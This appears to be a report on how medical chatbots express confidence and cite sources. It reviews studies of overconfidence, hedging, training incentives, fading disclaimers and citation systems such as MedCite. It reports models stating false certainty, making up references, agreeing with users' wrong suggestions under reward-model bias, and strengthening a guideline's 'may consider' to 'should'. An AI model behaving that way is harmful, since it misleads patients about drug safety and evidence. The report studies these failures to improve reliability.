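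*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers left out key details of medical questions. Leaving out these details affected the models' uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain did. This is worrying for patients, who often leave out details and rarely give a chatbot a list of options.

### Whether newer models are less overconfident

In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as a comparison for Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text (*Jev in Medicine*, 2026). They asked GPT-6 Sol to choose an answer and give a probability for each option. It was overconfident on all four question sets.

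| Questions | Number | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA, exam questions, some unanswerable | 1,373 | 97% | 83% |
| PubMedQA, research summaries | 500 | 92% | 78% |
| DiagnosisArena, difficult published cases | 915 | 91% | 82% |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* cases | 34 | 94% | 82% |

Most of GPT-6 Sol's errors on MetaMedQA came from questions with no answer. For 162 questions, the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer", and 100 of these concerned an organ that doesn't exist. GPT-6 Sol made that choice for 8.6% of the 162, so these questions account for about 148 of its 237 errors. It did better when the correct choice was "None of the above", which it selected 73.9% of the time.

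The model was right on 94.6% of the 1,096 questions that had an ordinary answer. If its confidence on these standard exam questions was also about 97%, it was barely overconfident on them. The researchers had not warned the model that some questions were unanswerable. In an earlier study they cite, such a warning raised GPT-4o's use of "I don't know" from 3.7% to about 50%.

PubMedQA tested whether the model could recognise uncertain evidence. The model read a research summary without its conclusion and answered the study's question with yes, no or maybe. When the correct answer was "maybe", GPT-6 Sol chose it only about a quarter of the time. In a conversation with a patient, the same mistake would mean giving a firm yes or no when studies conflict.

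GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence was still somewhat informative. It stated at least 90% confidence in 93% of its MetaMedQA answers, including 180 of its 237 errors, so a patient who saw "95%" would learn very little. But its AUROC was 0.80, because small differences near the top of the scale tracked accuracy. Of the roughly half of its answers with the highest confidence, 94% were right. It therefore resembles the imaginary model that states 99% when right and 90% when wrong, though it separates right answers from wrong ones much less cleanly. Software could use these small differences in confidence more easily than a person could.

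The trend across generations of OpenAI's models is uneven. On the Indian exam questions, GPT-4o's stated confidence was 12.5 percentage points above its accuracy, while GPT-5's was 2 points below. GPT-6 Sol's excess of 8 to 15 points is closer to GPT-4o's, but it was measured with different questions and prompts, so it does not necessarily mean that calibration has worsened. GPT-5 was less well calibrated on Han and colleagues' image cases, where its ECE was 0.18, than on the exam questions, where it was 0.04.

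Calibration also differs between companies' models. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best calibration on medical questions despite coming third for accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 came second for accuracy and fifth for calibration. Larger versions of GPT-5 were better calibrated than smaller ones. But on the image cases, Claude's ECE was 0.34, worse than GPT-5's and Gemini 3 Pro's, so a model's calibration rank depends on the task.

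Two tests on general subjects also found mismatches between stated confidence and accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong (2026)*, GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but got about 82% of answers right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried in other material. *ConfidenceBench (2026)* found that newer models were not always better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score and was consistently underconfident.

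Overconfidence has shrunk in some models but persists in the latest ones. On ordinary exam questions, rising accuracy alone narrows the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, because a model that always states 97% confidence looks well calibrated once it is right 95% of the time. Readers most need a warning about the remaining errors, but models still give many of those answers with very high confidence.

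### Whether "likely" keeps its meaning

Chatbots usually express doubt in words, which are less precise than percentages. A model might use "likely" differently from most people, but a reader could learn what it means by the word if it used it consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested whether 13 models used such words consistently across 11 sets of questions on varied subjects.

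The researchers told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when it was uncertain. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they asked it the same question several more times and calculated the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. They averaged these shares across all sentences containing "likely" to get the word's usual confidence level for that model and task. This method measures a model's consistency with itself, so it doesn't show whether the sentences were true.

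If "likely" has a stable meaning, the confidence it reflects on one task should predict the model's confidence when it uses the word on another. Averaged over all the hedges, GPT-5's predictions were off by 11 percentage points on new questions from the same task and by 26 points on a different task. A reader used to a chatbot's "likely" in one subject would therefore be poorly prepared to interpret it in another.

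Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, of 8 and 12 points, but the values of its hedges were so close together that predictions could hardly be far off. When a model's "possibly" and "almost certainly" express nearly the same confidence, readers learn little from which one it uses.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B, whether a sentence has a hedge is a more dependable signal than which hedge it has. Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order from task to task. The correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order every time, was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. But these rankings counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases, and when Liu and Cohan removed it, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. Someone reading the hedged answer about sertraline therefore can't infer much from "probably" rather than "possibly".

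### How exam questions differ from patients' questions

Nearly all these results come from questions written to have one right answer and to include every necessary detail. Patients' questions often have no single right answer and leave out necessary details. An exam cannot credit a model for asking about a missing detail, such as a past ulcer.

A list of options also makes a question easier. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho point out that o1 solved 61.9% of the DiagnosisArena cases when it could choose from four diagnoses, but 31.1% when it had to name the diagnosis itself. Good calibration with the list would not guarantee good calibration without it. If o1's stated confidence stayed the same without the list, its overconfidence would grow by about 31 percentage points.

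Many of these exams and their answers are also public, so models may have seen them in training, which would raise accuracy and could make high confidence look justified. Han and colleagues checked for this by comparing accuracy on cases published before and after February 2025. They found no significant difference, but only 22 cases were from the later period.

Results were much worse when researchers used patient records. Llama 3.1-70b's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.84 on licensing exam questions, but those of the closely related Llama3-70B were no better than chance at identifying disease in Gao and colleagues' patients. The exam result gave no indication of this failure, though the tasks differed in more than realism. The hospital data were mostly laboratory values, and the models had to predict a disease instead of choosing an answer. Both models are also old.

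On an exam question, a stated confidence also applies to a single answer, whereas a reply to a patient contains several claims. If a chatbot stated 85% confidence in its whole reply about sertraline, the reader would not know whether the doubt concerned the bleeding risk, the safety of paracetamol or the advice to avoid ibuprofen. Researchers would also struggle to score that figure, because the reply could be partly right. Testoni and Calixto say they mapped written answers back to exam options because a correct open-ended answer is hard to define.

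## Why training produces few sources and little expressed doubt

Chatbots often give no sources unless asked, and many state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Their training could partly explain both. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then adjust it towards answers that people prefer, and often also reward it for answers that software can verify as correct. Experiments on small open models provide fairly good evidence that these later stages raise confidence. Applying those results to what a patient reads in ChatGPT is still largely inference.

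### How a model learns a fact without its source

Learning to predict the next word doesn't require a model to keep track of where a fact came from. If 40 web pages state that SSRIs can cause stomach bleeding, the model can learn to predict that statement well without keeping any trace of where it appeared. The model has to predict a title or an author's name only where a page prints it, as with any other text.

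This account follows from how the training works, but that doesn't prove it is why models cite so badly from memory. *CitePretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea by changing the training. The researchers further trained small open Qwen models on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and fictional documents that the models could not have seen before. The models then had to answer questions from memory and name the document behind each statement. Software let them name only titles in the collection, so they could pick the wrong document but not invent one.

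The researchers compared several versions of the same model. One learned only the format of an answer with citations. Another also trained on the collection, with the document's title added after each stretch of text. A third trained to link facts to titles, using machine-written exercises that contained about seven times as much text as the collection. Some exercises required the model to answer questions about the contents of a named document, and others required it to give the title for a fact.

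| Correct citations, by origin of the questions | Format only | Titles added | Practice in linking | GPT-4.1, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Fictional documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% | not tested |

For scientific papers, answer quality hardly changed between the three versions (65.9, 65.7 and 66.6 out of 100), while the share of correct citations rose from under 1% to almost a third. GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 for answer quality but never cited the expected paper. A model can evidently learn a paper's findings without learning which paper they came from.

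In a further test, the model was trained on the fictional documents with titles added. It named the right title 27.0% of the time when given the full document, but only 7.8% of the time when given a question and its own answer. More training on the same documents raised the first figure to 74.6% and lowered the second to 6.0%. The extra training helped the model recognise a text, which is of little use to someone who wants to know where a single claim came from. With training in linking claims to their sources, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%.

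Wikipedia is a partial exception because its article titles are easy to guess. The article on sertraline is titled "Sertraline", so a model can often name the right page by naming the subject.

These results support the account that ordinary training loses the sources of facts because nothing in it requires the model to keep a fact and its source together. A different kind of training recovers some of those sources, but about two-thirds of the citations were still wrong afterwards. The marking was also strict for scientific papers, since only one title counted as correct even if another paper supported the same statement. GPT-4.1 had no list of permitted titles to choose from, so its zeros probably exaggerate how badly it cites. The trained models were small, and nobody knows whether the method would work on a collection the size of the medical literature.

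### Why rare facts are the most error-prone

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect invented details after this first stage. The argument covers facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

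The reasoning is based on a statistical method of Alan Turing's, which uses the number of facts that appear only once in a sample to estimate how many the sample missed. A naturalist who sees many species only once on a trip should expect to find many new ones on the next. Similarly, if a large share of the facts in the training data appear only once, many questions will concern facts that the model never saw and cannot work out from a pattern.

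The digits of a DOI or the page numbers of an obscure paper are much like birthdays. The theory therefore fits the results of the neurocritical care test, in which chatbots fabricated few references to blood pressure trials and many on brain monitoring. This is an inference, because Kalai and colleagues did not study references.

A model that answered "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question would make none of these errors, so they are unavoidable only for a model that continues to imitate its training text. Whether a released chatbot answers "I don't know" depends on what developers do after training it to imitate text.

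### Why rewards make a model surer than prediction does

Learning from text tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities, at least for short answers. Suppose 70% of the texts that raise a question answer it with A and 30% with B. The training software penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. A model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61. If it gives A 95%, its average penalty rises to 0.93, because it is penalised heavily on the texts that say B. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the texts.

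Suppose instead that the model is rewarded with one point whenever its answer matches the one a rater prefers, and raters prefer A 70% of the time. If the model answers A in 70% of its attempts, it earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average. If it answers A every time, it earns 0.70. The reward therefore pushes the model to always answer A, even though the raters still disagree. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which limits this effect but does not remove the incentive.

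The best-known demonstration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions on many subjects and compared the probability it assigned to each option with how often that option was right. The two matched closely before the later training stages but not afterwards, and the report states that "post-training hurts calibration significantly". The model did equally well on average before and after post-training on the exams OpenAI tested, so the loss of calibration wasn't simply a side effect of greater accuracy.

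The later stages of training don't always ruin calibration. On US medical exam questions, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its answer a probability of about 96%. GPT-3.5, the previous generation of OpenAI's models, was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

### Separating the stages after text prediction

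OpenAI's comparison combines all the training steps that came after the model learned to predict text. Later researchers used open models whose developers published a copy after each step. The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, still by predicting their words. Next comes preference training, often by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Some developers then add reinforcement learning in which software checks the model's final answer to, say, a maths problem and rewards the model only if it is correct.

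*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the original, one further trained to imitate examples, and one then trained with DPO as well. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This is what we would expect from the arithmetic above, since imitating examples uses the same penalty as learning from text.

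In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B through all four steps, using 22,267 trivia questions. They counted an answer as highly confident if its words had an average probability of at least 95%.

| After this step | Highly confident and right | Highly confident and wrong | Errors among highly confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
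| Imitating examples | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Right-or-wrong rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The number of highly confident errors rose at every step, from 63 to 258, 621 and 852. This almost fourteenfold increase overstates the change in reliability, because the model also became highly confident far more often when it was right. The last column is a better guide for someone deciding whether to believe a confident answer. A calibrated model should get at most 5% of such answers wrong, and this model met that standard only before the later training began.

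The direction of these results is more reliable than their size, because the paper's tables give different error counts for the same models. The measure is also sensitive to wording. In a second series of models, highly confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after training to imitate examples, then rose to 655 after preference training. Huang, Li and colleagues attribute the drop to 13 to longer answers, in which ordinary words such as "the" and "official" lower the average probability.

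Part of the confidence comes from the chat format. Removing the chat formatting from a Mistral model's questions reduced its highly confident errors from 1,630 to 864, still far above the original model's 63. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that chat models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own reply than when it comes from the user. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this finding as one reason chat models are poorly calibrated.

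Some studies find that training a model to imitate examples does not harm its calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of one small Qwen model on identical data by three methods. Imitation produced well-calibrated confidence and could restore calibration that earlier reinforcement learning had degraded. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that read both images and text, and found that fine-tuning improved calibration more often than it worsened it. The evidence that preference training and right-or-wrong rewards harm calibration is therefore stronger than the evidence that later training in general does.

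All of these experiments measured probabilities inside the model or confidence that researchers extracted from it. Patients see neither, so the experiments don't explain why a chatbot writes "Paracetamol is safer" without "probably".

### Whether raters mark down hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four public collections of paired texts in which raters had marked one text of each pair as better. The raters had a small bias against hedges, which appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. They also did not favour assertive phrases such as "I'm certain", which appeared in 2.72% of the preferred texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones.

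Even the small bias is hard to interpret from these counts. Writers who hedge may know less about the subject, so raters may have rejected their text for its content rather than for words like "probably".

The same team then examined a reward model, the program that learns from raters' choices and scores new answers during preference training. They asked only about capital cities and varied only the opening of the reply. Plain openings such as "The answer is" scored 4.03 on average, assertive ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The units have no meaning outside this reward model, so nobody can tell how much it magnified the raters' bias. But the order matches how chatbots usually answer, with a plain statement that is neither hedged nor assertive.

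Zhou and colleagues also compared models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families from before and after preference training. When asked to indicate their certainty, the earlier versions used more hedges than assertive phrases, and the later versions did the opposite. Companies change more than one thing between versions, so this comparison suggests but doesn't prove that preference training caused the shift.

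Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, came closer to showing cause and effect. They attached a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of an answer and a low score (0 to 3) to an identical copy. Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when raters had rejected the answer. In separate tests, models' stated confidence was high more often after preference training than before it.

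The team then corrected a reward model so that it gave higher scores to high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, and used it to train new models. On school maths problems, Llama3-8B's calibration error was 6.44 percentage points lower than after ordinary preference training, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. A model trained on the same prompts with the uncorrected reward model was less well calibrated. That comparison is the best evidence that the reward itself causes some of the overconfidence. However, it measured confidence as a number that the models gave on request, and the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

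### Whether newer reward models have the same bias

These studies are from 2024, so developers have had time to respond. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five reward models, including the old one that Zhou and colleagues had used and one that led a widely used ranking.

One paper set out how a reward model should rank four kinds of answer, from best to worst: correct and unhedged, correct but hedged, wrong but hedged, and wrong and unhedged. The hedge was always "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and the questions covered general knowledge, reasoning and maths.

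All five reward models gave higher scores to wrong answers stated plainly than to wrong answers that were hedged. They also became worse at picking the right answer when it was hedged and the wrong one was not, with accuracy falling by an average of 22.6%. A model trained with such scores would be penalised for admitting doubt when it was wrong, which is when a reader needs the admission.

Fein and colleagues also attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each right answer and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. In the newer reward models, the preferred label was somewhat correlated with whether the model had picked the right answer over the wrong ones. The correlation was 0.35 for the best reward model and zero for the oldest, where 1 would be a perfect match. This seems to be real progress, but a correlation of 0.35 still leaves a lot of misplaced confidence.

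The five reward models also rewarded agreement with the user. The researchers kept only questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models gave the higher score to the reply that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Someone who tells a chatbot that ibuprofen is surely fine to take with sertraline may therefore get an answer that expresses less doubt than someone who asks neutrally.

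Fein and colleagues did not train any chatbots with these reward models, so they can't say how much of the bias a finished model inherits. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also use private reward models, which may be better or worse. None of the three teams scored links or disclaimers, so we can learn very little about whether preference training discourages sources from the evidence that it discourages hedges.

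### Doubt that a model can still state

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that models retained some useful information about their uncertainty after preference training. They tested five chat models on trivia, science and common misconceptions. For each question, they compared the model's stated confidence with how often it repeated the same answer in ten attempts.

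On trivia, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for agreement between attempts. ChatGPT's errors were 0.068 and 0.140. Stated confidence had a much smaller advantage on science questions, where ChatGPT's errors were 0.234 and 0.256, and Claude 1 did worse when it stated its confidence. Asking for several possible answers with a probability for each reduced error more. When ChatGPT had to list four, its error on the science questions fell to 0.065. Llama 2 improved less consistently.

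The findings of Tian and colleagues and of Leng and colleagues can both hold because the two teams made different comparisons. Tian and colleagues compared two measures of confidence in one finished model, while Leng and colleagues compared the same measure before and after preference training. A model's stated confidence can become less reliable during training and still be more useful than how consistently it gives the same answer. Results also vary with the model and the questions, and in the later medical exam tests, stated confidence was a worse guide than token probability.

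Tian and colleagues' result suggests that unhedged answers reflect a learned style more than missing information about uncertainty. At least some models could give a reasonable percentage for their confidence when a researcher asked for one, but they rarely expressed doubt when answering ordinary questions. Preference training is a plausible source of this style.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

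Kalai and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how tests are scored rather than on anyone's taste in wording. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Answering scores better whenever p is above zero, so even a blind guess among four options, worth 0.25 points on average, scores better than saying "I don't know".

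A penalty for errors changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore scores higher than abstaining only if p is greater than t.

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 70% likely to be right would earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. The paper's text gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which doesn't match its own formula. With a penalty of 2, the same answer would earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 points on average, so the model should answer.

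| Average score for answering | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| t = 0.5, penalty 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| t = 0.75, penalty 3 | −2 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| t = 0.9, penalty 9 | −6.5 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the threshold in the instructions so a model can adjust to it. In principle, the penalty should reflect the harm a mistake would do, and a wrong answer about a drug interaction can do far more harm than one about a birthday. They consider such penalties impractical because the harm depends on the question and on who is asking. A stated threshold, even an arbitrary one, at least gives the model a rule for when to abstain.

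"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular tests, nine of which grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores answers from 1 to 10, and the instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer that contains errors. The paper argues that adding a few tests that reward caution would not help much as long as the results companies advertise come from tests that penalise it.

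The argument explains missing abstentions better than missing hedges. A grader that checks only the final answer gives "probably paracetamol" the same score as "paracetamol", so it neither penalises nor rewards the hedge. It doesn't reward a correct citation either. Whether the model keeps hedging and citing sources therefore depends on the rest of its training.

Kalai and colleagues also argue only about what a model would do if it pursued test scores; they did not train one to check. Other studies provide some of the missing evidence. In *The Alignment Paradox*, right-or-wrong rewards added 231 highly confident errors to those already present after preference training. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such rewards also made models more overconfident on maths problems. But those models were already badly overconfident before the rewards began, with calibration errors above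 0.3, so the rewards can't have been the only cause.

Health tests differ in how they treat uncertainty. HealthBench gives points for explaining uncertainty and takes points away for false certainty, so a company training its models to do well on it would have some reason to encourage hedges. How much a model hedges presumably depends on how much weight the company gives to each kind of test, which outsiders can't see.

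### Why a model that can search may not show sources

Training cannot fully explain why answers lack links to sources. Gemini 3.5 Flash usually returned sources through the developer interface, but the Gemini app rarely showed any, which suggests that Google's design of the app is part of the reason.

For ChatGPT, the effects of design and training are harder to separate. The small OpenAI model that researchers tested could choose whether to search, and rarely did so unless the prompt asked for sources. It must have learned that habit, perhaps because OpenAI rewarded it for avoiding unnecessary searches or because it saw few examples of searching for everyday questions. Either would be an effect of training, but a different one from losing track of where a fact came from.

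Companies have a motive to search less because searching costs money. Huang, Chen and colleagues estimate that a standard way of answering from retrieved documents requires the model to process about 130 times as much text per question as answering from memory, which adds expense and makes the user wait. Yet Perplexity's model searches every time, so cost does not force a company to leave out sources. A company that built its product around search has more reason to pay for them.

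### Why disclaimers disappeared

At least four explanations compete for the near-disappearance of "I am not a doctor" between 2022 and 2025, and some of them overlap.

Rising accuracy may be one reason models give fewer disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues found that the more accurate a model was on medical images, the less often it included disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was strongest for mammograms, at −0.70, and was not statistically significant for skin images or chest X-rays taken separately. Newer models tend to be more accurate, but they also differ from older ones in many other ways. Accuracy could have made developers comfortable with removing disclaimers, or the two trends could have coincided.

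The rapid drop in disclaimers is evidence against a gradual effect of improving accuracy. Sharma and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-4o from 2024. The May version included a disclaimer in 11.7% of its answers about mammograms, the August version in 1.7% and the November version in none. OpenAI probably did not repeat all of the model's initial training between those dates. A change in the later training, or in the rules that guided it, would more easily explain this drop.

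Developers have the means to make such a change. For GPT-4, OpenAI described a system in which a person writes a rubric, a copy of GPT-4 classifies each new answer by it, and the classification raises or lowers the reward. The rubric can distinguish, for example, a refusal in the desired style from an evasive or rambling one. OpenAI used the system partly because earlier training had left its models too cautious in places, "refusing innocuous requests or excessively hedging".

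One of OpenAI's examples shows the kind of edit this can produce. When a user asked where to find cheap cigarettes, the answer from an early GPT-4 described the model as an AI made by OpenAI, stated that its programming did not allow it to help, and included a warning about smoking. The later version's answer dropped the self-description, kept a short health warning and listed places to buy them. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 followed its policies on sensitive requests, including requests for medical advice, 29% more often than GPT-3.5. The report does not describe how those policies treated disclaimers, so it shows that written rules can remove such sentences but does not establish that a rule caused the removal in this example.

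OpenAI and Anthropic have since published long statements of how their models should behave, called the Model Spec and Claude's constitution. A published rule is good evidence of what a company wants, but weaker evidence of why a model's behaviour changed. Readers can't tell from the rule how strongly the company trained the model on it, or whether the behaviour had already changed before the rule appeared.

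Users' dislike of boilerplate is another possible explanation, probably acting through preference training. People who have read the same warning many times may well choose the answer without it, and the reward model would then learn from their choices. The bias against hedges makes this plausible, but a disclaimer doesn't weaken a particular claim as a hedge does, so raters may treat the two differently. This would be easy to test with Leng and colleagues' method, by attaching "I am not a doctor" to one of two identical answers and comparing the scores.

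Warnings disappeared unevenly, and any explanation based on a general distaste for them also has to account for that. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely gave disclaimers when answering written questions but still gave them for most chest X-rays, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had given them mostly for mental health. Sharma and colleagues suggest that companies' policies may have focused on emotionally sensitive subjects, and that developers may have been more careful with images because reading them was a newer ability. Both suggestions are guesses, and both involve deliberate choices about particular uses.

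No public experiment isolates the cause of the fall in medical disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues say they can't attribute it to specific design changes because companies don't disclose how these safety features work. For a convincing test, researchers would start with a model that had not yet gone through preference training. They would train two copies in the same way, except that the reward for one would penalise disclaimers, and then ask both the same 500 patient questions. They could repeat this with a written rule in place of the penalty, or with more accurate models. Researchers can already run this experiment on a small scale with open models, but only the companies could run it on the chatbots that patients use.

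## Methods for attaching sources to answers

A chatbot that gives sources can search for documents before the model writes an answer, after it has written one, or not at all, and each method leads to different mistakes.

### Before writing, after writing or from memory

Chouhan and Gertz (2025), in *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, set out the three options. For the question about sertraline and ibuprofen, they would work like this:

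| Order of work | What the model receives | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve, then write | The question and several documents about the two drugs | An answer that cites some of those documents |
| Write, then search | The question only | An answer from memory, with documents that the software found afterwards for each sentence |
| Cite from memory | The question only | An answer with references that the model recalled or made up |

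When a system searches before writing its answer, the search relies on the wording of the question. A search for "sertraline ibuprofen" may return many sources about bleeding but none about paracetamol, so any sentence in the answer that recommends paracetamol would have no source or an unsuitable one.

Searching for sources after the model has written its answer makes a match more likely, because a sentence from the answer can serve as the query. But the model wrote that answer from memory, and the search looks for documents that agree with it. If the answer is out of date, an equally old paper may fully support it.

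A model that cites from memory doesn't need to run a search, but the software then has nothing to check the references against. The neurocritical care test and CitePretrain showed that many of these references are wrong.

Systems that search can still find the wrong document, misread the right one, or fail to cite a document that gives good support for a claim. For example, claude-opus-5 misread a source when it changed "may consider" to "should". Readers who open the links can catch the first two mistakes, but they can't tell whether an uncited claim has good support or none.

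### How MedCite combines two searches

Wang, Tan and colleagues (*MedCite*, 2025) compared these approaches and then built a system that searches before and after writing an answer. They mainly used yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, the biomedical collection that also supplied VeriCite's questions, and the software searched 24.6 million PubMed documents.

The citations were scored on recall and precision. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations when read together. Citation precision is the share of citations that support at least part of the statement they are attached to.

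Suppose an answer states that ibuprofen and sertraline together raise the risk of stomach bleeding, and cites one paper on the combination and one on sertraline and sleep. It then states that paracetamol is safer and works as well for headaches, and cites a page that mentions only safety. The citations fully support one of the two statements, so recall is 50%. Two of the three citations give at least partial support, so precision is 67%.

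When citing from memory, the two smaller models, Llama-3-8B and UltraMedical, could not follow the instructions and gave references that were wrong, made up or badly formatted. GPT-4o formatted its references well, but they all dated from before 2018. Wang and colleagues did not score these references because they could not retrieve the papers' text automatically.

The other approaches gave these results on BioASQ:

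| Model and method | Right answers | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, retrieve then write | 85.0% | 35.4% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, write then search | 72.1% | 64.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, MedCite | 85.0% | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o, retrieve then write | 92.6% | 53.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o, write then search | 87.7% | 79.6% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o, MedCite | 92.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |

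The paper lists the retrieve-then-write scores in a different order from its column headings. This report uses the order that fits the paper's combined scores.

Searching for sources after writing the answer produced much better citations but worse answers. The contrast was even greater on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research findings. GPT-4o answered 50.6% of these correctly when it wrote before searching, compared with 75.6% when it had documents to read. Yet its citations fully supported 75.9% of the statements in the answers it wrote before searching. One likely reason is that models fill their explanations with background facts, such as "peptides are short chains of amino acids", which are easy to source but do little to answer the question.

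MedCite gets the benefits of both approaches by searching twice:

1. The software searches for documents relevant to the question, and the model writes an answer that cites them.
2. The software searches again for each statement, first by keyword and then by ranking the results for similarity of meaning.
3. A language model selects the documents that support the statement.
4. The system combines the citations from both stages and removes duplicates.

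The second search never changes the answer, which is why MedCite's accuracy matches that of retrieve-then-write exactly.

In a separate comparison using Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues tested how much each part of the second stage helped. Choosing citations only from the first set of documents gave 54.7% recall and 41.4% precision. Running a new search for each statement raised recall to 65.7% and precision to 47.7%. Having a language model select citations from the new results left recall almost unchanged but raised precision to 61.0%.

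Keywords mattered more than they usually do in modern search. For a statement about chlorotoxin, a search by meaning returned a document about a different toxin, calitoxin. Drug names cause the same problem, since a paper on a closely related drug can look like a good match for a claim it doesn't support.

Some of MedCite's gain in recall may come from citing more documents, because the judge reads all of a statement's citations together and an extra one is more likely to raise recall than lower it. But precision, which penalizes unnecessary citations, also rose. The automatic judging is too imprecise to separate systems a few points apart, but GPT-4o's recall rose by 31 points. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, doctors agreed with each other at 0.83 for recall and 0.66 for precision, while the best of eight models agreed with them at 0.62 and 0.54.

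### Support that the model leaves uncited

Attaching sources to answers is harder when the sources are a patient's own records. Chouhan and Gertz worked on a shared task in which systems answer patients' questions from excerpts of their clinical notes. For each of 20 development cases, annotators had marked the sentences in the notes that were essential to the answer.

The study's best system ran a search first, then used Llama-3.3-70B to write the answer. Of the sentences it cited, 62% were essential, but it cited only 26% of all the essential sentences. The search had found 64% of them, so the model did not cite more than half of the essential sentences it received.

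The task's organisers gave the same model every sentence, but this helped only a little: its citations covered 33% of the essential sentences. Some omissions were unavoidable because answers had to be short, but a better search engine alone would not have solved the problem.

Searching after writing did worse here, with 35% precision and 22% recall, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found. Chouhan and Gertz matched statements to sources by similarity of wording and meaning, whereas Wang and colleagues' MedCite has a language model judge whether a document supports the statement. The many abbreviations in clinical notes also make matching by similarity harder. Whether the search comes before or after writing may therefore matter less than how well the software recognises that a source supports a statement.

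### Checking and rewriting each claim

If MedCite finds no support for a claim, the claim stays in the answer. Atomic fact-checking goes further by rewriting claims that fail a check. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tested a version with five steps:

1. The model answers the question using passages from medical guidelines.
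2. It splits its answer into single claims, typically about seven.
3. The software finds the seven closest guideline passages for each claim, and the model marks the claim true or false.
4. The model rewrites the false claims and checks them again, for up to three rounds.
5. It puts the corrected claims back into the answer.

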